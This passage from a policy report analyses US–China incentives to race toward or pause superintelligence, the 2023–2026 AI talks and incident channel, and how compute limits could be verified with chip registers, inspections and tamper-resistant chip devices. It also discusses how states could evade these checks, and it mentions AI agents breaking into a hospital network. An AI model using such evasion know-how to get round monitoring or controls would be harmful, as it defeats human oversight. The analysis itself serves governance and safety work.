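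### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be before self-interest led a state to pause. They use these quantities:

- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 it gets nothing.
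- *s* is the chance that a racing state's system is safe. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses is completely safe.
- *σ* (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a state's speed and skill determine whether it wins.
- *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* is the boost from racing. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*).

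If *σ* is 0.2, for example, *B* is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 2.1. Two equal rivals start with even odds, so if only one of them races, it wins 68 per cent of the time. If *σ* is 0.1, it wins 82 per cent of the time.

For equal rivals, pausing together is stable, meaning that neither gains by racing alone, if

*C* ≥ 0.5 × *W* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

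Pausing is a state's best choice even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.5 × *s* × *W* × (exp(*B*) − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

With *W* at 1 and *s* at 0.85, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Uncertainty (*σ*) | *C* at which pausing together is stable | *C* at which pausing is best even against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the ratio is between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 2.16 both pause. When speed and skill matter more, as in the second row, leaders have to fear catastrophe much more before they will pause. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good would pause in every case in the table.

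Within a trust dilemma, the trust a state needs in its rival falls quickly as the feared catastrophe gets worse. With *σ* at 0.2, a state has to be about 70 per cent sure that its rival will pause if *C* is 1, but only about 6 per cent sure if *C* is 2. If *σ* is 0.1 and *C* is still 2, it has to be about 79 per cent sure.

These thresholds are low partly because a state that "pauses" in the model still develops superintelligence, but slowly enough to be completely safe. Even a mutual pause ends with one state winning, and a state that pauses against a racer still wins 32 per cent of the time when *σ* is 0.2. Such a pause is very different from the ban that the Future of Life Institute wants, although Roussel and colleagues use their model to defend a moratorium.

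If pausing meant stopping altogether, a state that stopped could not win against a racing rival, and it would face the same danger from the rival's system as before. Racing would be the better choice however large *C* was, so the right-hand column would have no threshold. A mutual halt could still be stable, but it would need a larger *C*. If the halt were worth 0.5 to each state and a state that broke it were certain to win, *C* would have to be at least 2.33. The model therefore supports a mutual agreement more than it supports stopping alone.

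The states may also be unequal. Suppose *σ* is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both went at the same pace. Once *C* reaches 1.35, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway. The follower has more to gain from cutting corners and joins a pause only if *C* is at least 3.56. This suggests that a leader can take more care, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and that if the United States is ahead, China would be harder to persuade to pause.

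The 15 per cent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but Roussel and colleagues also note that typical estimates of the risk of human extinction are around 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk and *σ* at 0.2, the thresholds become 1.21 and 1.70. A mutual pause is then harder to sustain because racing is less dangerous, but pausing alone is easier because a racing state in the model gains only as much speed as it gives up in safety, so a careful racer gains little.

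The model has only two players and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause less stable, and that in a longer game a state might pause only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead. The model also assumes that both states agree about *C* and that the race ends when one of them wins. It lets states only race or pause, but governments could also spend more on safety without stopping, or follow Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, which aims to avoid disaster during the race rather than to win or slow it. Roussel and colleagues' paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

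### Technologies that states gave up

States have limited or declined to pursue several dangerous technologies, so they do not always seek whatever might give a rival an advantage. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has written about this kind of restraint.

Biological weapons are the most serious example outside the nuclear case. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, even though he had no deal with the Soviet Union and no way to check what it was doing. A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, followed in 1972. Abraham and colleagues cite it as a case of adversaries who recognised a shared danger and chose restraint.

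The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The case shows that a state, here the United States, can give up a dangerous weapon while its rival goes on building it, but also that a rival can cheat on a huge scale for years.

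The United States could tolerate cheating on a ban on biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Its military also doubted that germs were much use in battle, since they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. American officials had another reason to support a ban, which was to discourage a weapon that much poorer countries could make. A government would feel less secure if it expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent.

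Governments gave up less when they restricted human cloning. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning was not binding, and the United States still has no federal ban, yet nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person has been born. The technique was unsafe, many people found it repugnant, and cloning people would have given a state no obvious advantage over its rivals.

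From 1967 to 1972 the American military used weather modification in South-East Asia, seeding clouds to make more rain fall on North Vietnamese supply routes. Once this became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty, which opened for signature in 1977 and bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It allows peaceful weather modification, which China now carries out on a large scale. The military results had been modest and hard to measure, so the superpowers gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

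None of these technologies was expected to give a state power comparable to what Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. Biological weapons could have killed as many people as nuclear weapons, but they could not have made a country richer or disarmed its enemies. The atomic bomb was expected to give states great power, and in 1946 the superpowers failed to agree on international control of it under the Baruch Plan. The examples therefore show that states do not build everything they can, but they do not rule out that states will build anything they think decisive.

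Superintelligence, like a biological weapon, might harm its owner. American generals had little use for biological weapons because they could not aim them. Governments might similarly lose interest in superintelligence if they came to doubt that anyone could control it, and they could keep the AI systems they already found useful. Much depends on whether they are convinced of the danger before someone builds a superintelligence.

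### Pressures inside each country

The models treat each state as a single player with one aim, but a government may race for reasons that have little to do with its rival, such as competition among domestic companies. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. Several of Google's closest competitors are also American, so an agreement with China would not remove that pressure.

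A government could slow the race without foreign help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each help in some conditions. To this extent, the speed of the race is a domestic policy choice, though companies lobby to influence it. According to Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

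Elections may also push governments to move faster. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to think about the next election, so it may prefer quick gains to avoiding a danger that might arrive after it has left office. China's leaders don't face contested elections. That might help them keep to an unpopular pause, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see who is pressing them to go faster.

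Public opinion could work against a race. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy. The result also doesn't show what respondents would want if China kept developing superintelligence. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent said that AI posed risks to humanity.

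Roussel and colleagues argue that such concern is reaching governments. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. In the model's terms, a large part of the public may put *C* much higher than the president does.

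Leaders may also have a personal stake in winning. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them. Such a leader would place a higher value on winning than the value normally used in the formula, and would accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

### Can predicting a race help to cause one?

A prediction that both states will race can cause a race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would race anyway. In the earlier example, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. A government that was 50 per cent sure would hold back. If speeches and reports about an unstoppable race lowered its confidence to 40 per cent, it would start racing even though its rival had done nothing. The rival would then have a good reason to race too, and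 the prediction would seem to have been right.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of global dominance could set off an intense arms race. The remark by a Chinese participant at the 2025 conference in Shanghai is some evidence that American talk of dominance has weakened the case for caution in China. But this is one person's account, and a government deciding whether to race would also look at its rival's budgets, chips and data centres. The evidence therefore does not show that rhetoric alone is driving the race.

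Trust can build in the same way. Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement would need the most checking at the start, and that each state would become more confident as it watched the other comply. They don't think promises alone would be enough, because no realistic promise can bind a state that believes its survival is at stake.

Hopeful predictions are risky too. In a trust dilemma, a government that wrongly expects restraint gets the worst outcome, so it cannot ignore real evidence of a race for fear of encouraging one. It also needs to know whether its rival would hold back in return. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but he decided without finding out whether they would hold back if the United States did. The work they had already begun suggests that they might not have.

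## What could the rivals agree on, and could they check it?

In a trust dilemma, a state that would rather hold back needs its rival to promise to hold back too, and a way to check whether the rival is keeping that promise. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either builds.

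### Three years of talks

At their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from China's Fudan University, describes the talks more warmly, as "in-depth discussions" of risks and global governance. The planned second round did not take place after Trump returned to office.

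Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, alarmed both governments and revived the idea of an emergency line. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by the term (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, 2026).

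On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of these talks. Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical.

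| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI", so the American term does not show that China has agreed to discuss superintelligence in the strict sense. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

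Neither leader was preparing to limit AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Afterwards, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

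In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* quotes him as saying the next day that he and Xi had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms.

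In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. No written statement includes the understanding on human control of military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, whereas both governments put the September agreement in writing.

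The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In early December Trump said only that China would have some kind of representation there, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. The G20 itself is unlikely to produce rules, because the host, the United States, has asked it not to govern AI.

### How an incident channel would work

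In a case like the Ohio hospital's, a warning could fail at several points. The Chinese company would have to notice the break-in and tell its government. Officials there would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, reach someone in Washington who could act, and describe what happened without giving away secrets.

Reporting by companies is the least developed part. Triolo pointed out that both governments would have to require it, and some existing rules have similar requirements. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but mainly cover incidents on the operators' own systems. Neither set of rules was designed to warn a foreign government, and 15 days would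 be far too slow for that.

The two governments have not published a threshold either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's standard of a national security event would let each government judge its own accidents, so an embarrassed government could decide that an incident was not serious enough to count. A list of automatic triggers, such as any unauthorised entry into a foreign hospital or government network, would leave governments less discretion.

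Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new bodies. The staff would have to be on duty at all hours and have permission to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so an existing line may still be useless in a crisis. The September texts do not say who would staff the channel.

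The problem of secrets is probably easier to solve. A useful warning would cover which systems the agents had entered, when, and how to recognise and block them. It could leave out the model's weights and how the company trained it. But if the agents had used an unknown software flaw, describing it would also show the other government how to exploit it. The two sides could agree to tell the software's maker first.

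A warning is most believable if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because a state that had ordered the attack would have little reason to help stop it. A message sent after the victim complains could equally be a cover story. The channel's value therefore depends on how well the companies do their own monitoring. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Only that agreement and a few domestic rules made for other purposes demonstrably exist.

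### From shared tests to a halt

Sharing methods for testing AI models would require the least from the two countries. Each would benefit from better tests even if the other ignored them, so neither would need to check much. Test results are more sensitive because they show how capable an unreleased model is, but the countries could share methods without sharing results. Americans can already test many Chinese models independently because the companies publish the weights, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with Mythos.

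Limits on particular uses of AI would require each government to give up something it might want. Before the Beijing summit, the two governments were considering three risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fudan University cites: failures of advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave uncontrollably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models. Neither government wants criminals to have such tools, but the obvious remedy, restricting the release of powerful open-weight models, would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which keep most of their best models closed. Limits on autonomous weapons would affect the two countries more equally but would be harder to check, because an army could remove the human from a drone's controls with a software update.

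Coordinating the pace of development, as Dario Amodei proposed in September, would go further. Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, for example by capping how much a developer may use to train one model. But a fixed cap would become looser as methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months, then after two years a developer under the same cap could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. To keep capabilities level, the two governments would have to halve the cap every eight months. They would also have to limit the computing power used to run AI systems, or a developer could use existing models to automate its research.

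The most demanding proposal is to halt development, as in the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025. Its short Statement on Superintelligence does not say who would enforce the ban. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer and was one of the three men who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

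A halt that banned every training run above a certain size could be easier to check than a slower pace, because inspectors who found a very large run would not have to measure it precisely. A ban on superintelligence alone would be much harder to check. Companies would go on training large models for ordinary purposes, and inspectors would have to judge in advance which models might be superintelligent.

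Neither a cap nor a halt is close to adoption. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the present relationship would allow, according to VOA.

### Ways of checking

A state could begin by counting chips, because a leading model needs many thousands of them and few factories can make the best ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, but they don't always know where the chips ended up.

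If a country has a million advanced chips and the register misses 2 per cent of them, 20,000 chips go uncounted. If those were Nvidia H100s, they would use about 28 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. In a month or two, they could probably train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Unless the people using them had much better methods, that model could not compete with the leading models of 2026, so a register could miss a small share of chips and still be useful.

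Satellites can already find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and measurements of heat or electricity use suggest how heavily the chips are being used. A 28-megawatt site would be much easier to hide. An aluminium smelter can use hundreds of megawatts, so a small data centre next to one would hardly change the area's electricity use. No one outside a building can tell whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

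Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips and ask what they had been used for, but a developer might give them false records. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this. The chips would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model being trained, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This would have to happen somewhere secure, because the records would contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

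Whistleblowers could reveal things that leave no physical trace, such as a new training method or an order to deceive inspectors. They would probably expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating. An American employee can go to a journalist or a member of Congress, whereas a Chinese employee who revealed a state secret would risk a long prison sentence. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore seem unfair in Washington.

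| Method | What it could miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Smuggled chips, secret production | Partly: manufacturers have sales records, but no shared register exists |
| Satellites and power use | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspections | Sites that nobody has declared | People could count chips now, but the checks on training need more work and both governments' consent |
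| Whistleblowers | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Yes, but unevenly |
| Devices in chips | Chips without the device, and devices someone has tampered with | No |

These methods work better together. Inspectors could find an undeclared site by satellite and learn from a whistleblower which records to examine. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating and report any they find to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons programmes.

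### A device in every chip

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a security device attached to each powerful AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" inside it would let outsiders verify claims about what the chip had done or would do. For example, it might confirm that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size. It could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to tamper with it.

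Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that America's National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides could design the device together and justify every choice, which would make it harder to slip in a hidden weakness. Each device could also contain two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their answers differ. Each side could also build the sealed enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Aarne and Petrie would not let one side alone build the rival's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let that side restrict the rival's chips.

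The two sides would also have to watch the factories. Each could station staff there, and the machines could be set to make only the approved design. Finished devices would go to customers at random, so a cheat could not arrange to buy a batch it had tampered with. Inspectors would test about one device in 1,000 in great detail. This would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000.

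Such sampling works best against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, which would need many compromised chips. It works badly against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of the system. Inspectors who tested one device in 1,000 would almost certainly miss that device, so they would have to rely on the enclosure and on guards at the data centre.

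FlexHEGs would also do nothing about chips already in use, which lack them. Governments would have to register those chips and stop anyone from secretly amassing large numbers of them. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but a very secure one would take longer. They expect the first versions to be improvised and perhaps not something rival states could fully trust. An agreement made in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on the older methods.

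### Who would lose from a limit?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Washington has given them some reason for suspicion by keeping chip controls out of the September talks and tightening them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

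Many Americans fear the opposite. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind, wins concessions and later turns them to its advantage. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration. Washington came to think both had put American companies at a disadvantage. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks on governing AI because they saw the race as winner-takes-all.

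These fears are hard to ease together because wherever a limit is set, one side loses. Suppose the United States has reached level 8 in AI and China level 6. If both stop where they are, the United States keeps its lead, as China fears. If both may go up to level 8 but no further, China can catch up, as Washington fears. A deal would have to compensate the losing side. The United States could offer China more chips in return for a freeze, but the chips might also help China break it. FlexHEGs could make this exchange safer by making the chips report or refuse forbidden work. China would accept them only if it was sure that Washington could not also use them to switch the chips off.

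Smaller steps largely avoid this problem, because an incident warning or a better test does not change who is ahead. Even McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a more hawkish think tank, believes such talks involve much process but little substance, according to the Fudan scholars. The talks since 2023 give that criticism some support, which is a reason to make the incident channel work before attempting more. A government would also learn something from how its rival handled the first real warning.

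### Hidden progress in algorithms

Developing better algorithms is the hardest kind of cheating to detect, because a small team could do it in an ordinary office. But the team would still need chips to test its ideas and run the resulting system, so an agreement that controlled chips could slow the cheating even if it went undetected.

In the earlier example, a state using only the 2 per cent of its chips that it had hidden would need methods 50 times as efficient as today's to match what all its chips could do now. As a rough estimate, this would take nearly four years if efficiency kept doubling every eight months. It would probably take longer, because researchers achieved that rate with far more computing power for experiments than the secret project would have. In that time, a whistleblower might come forward or a spy might learn of the project.

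If AI systems made research ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner supposes, the same improvement would take four or five months. A register that missed 2 per cent of the chips might then no longer be good enough, and inspectors who came twice a year could arrive too late. The two governments could leave more room for error by cutting the computing power anyone may use, but this would also force the honest side to give up more. A limit they could check would be easier to agree on while people still do most of the research.
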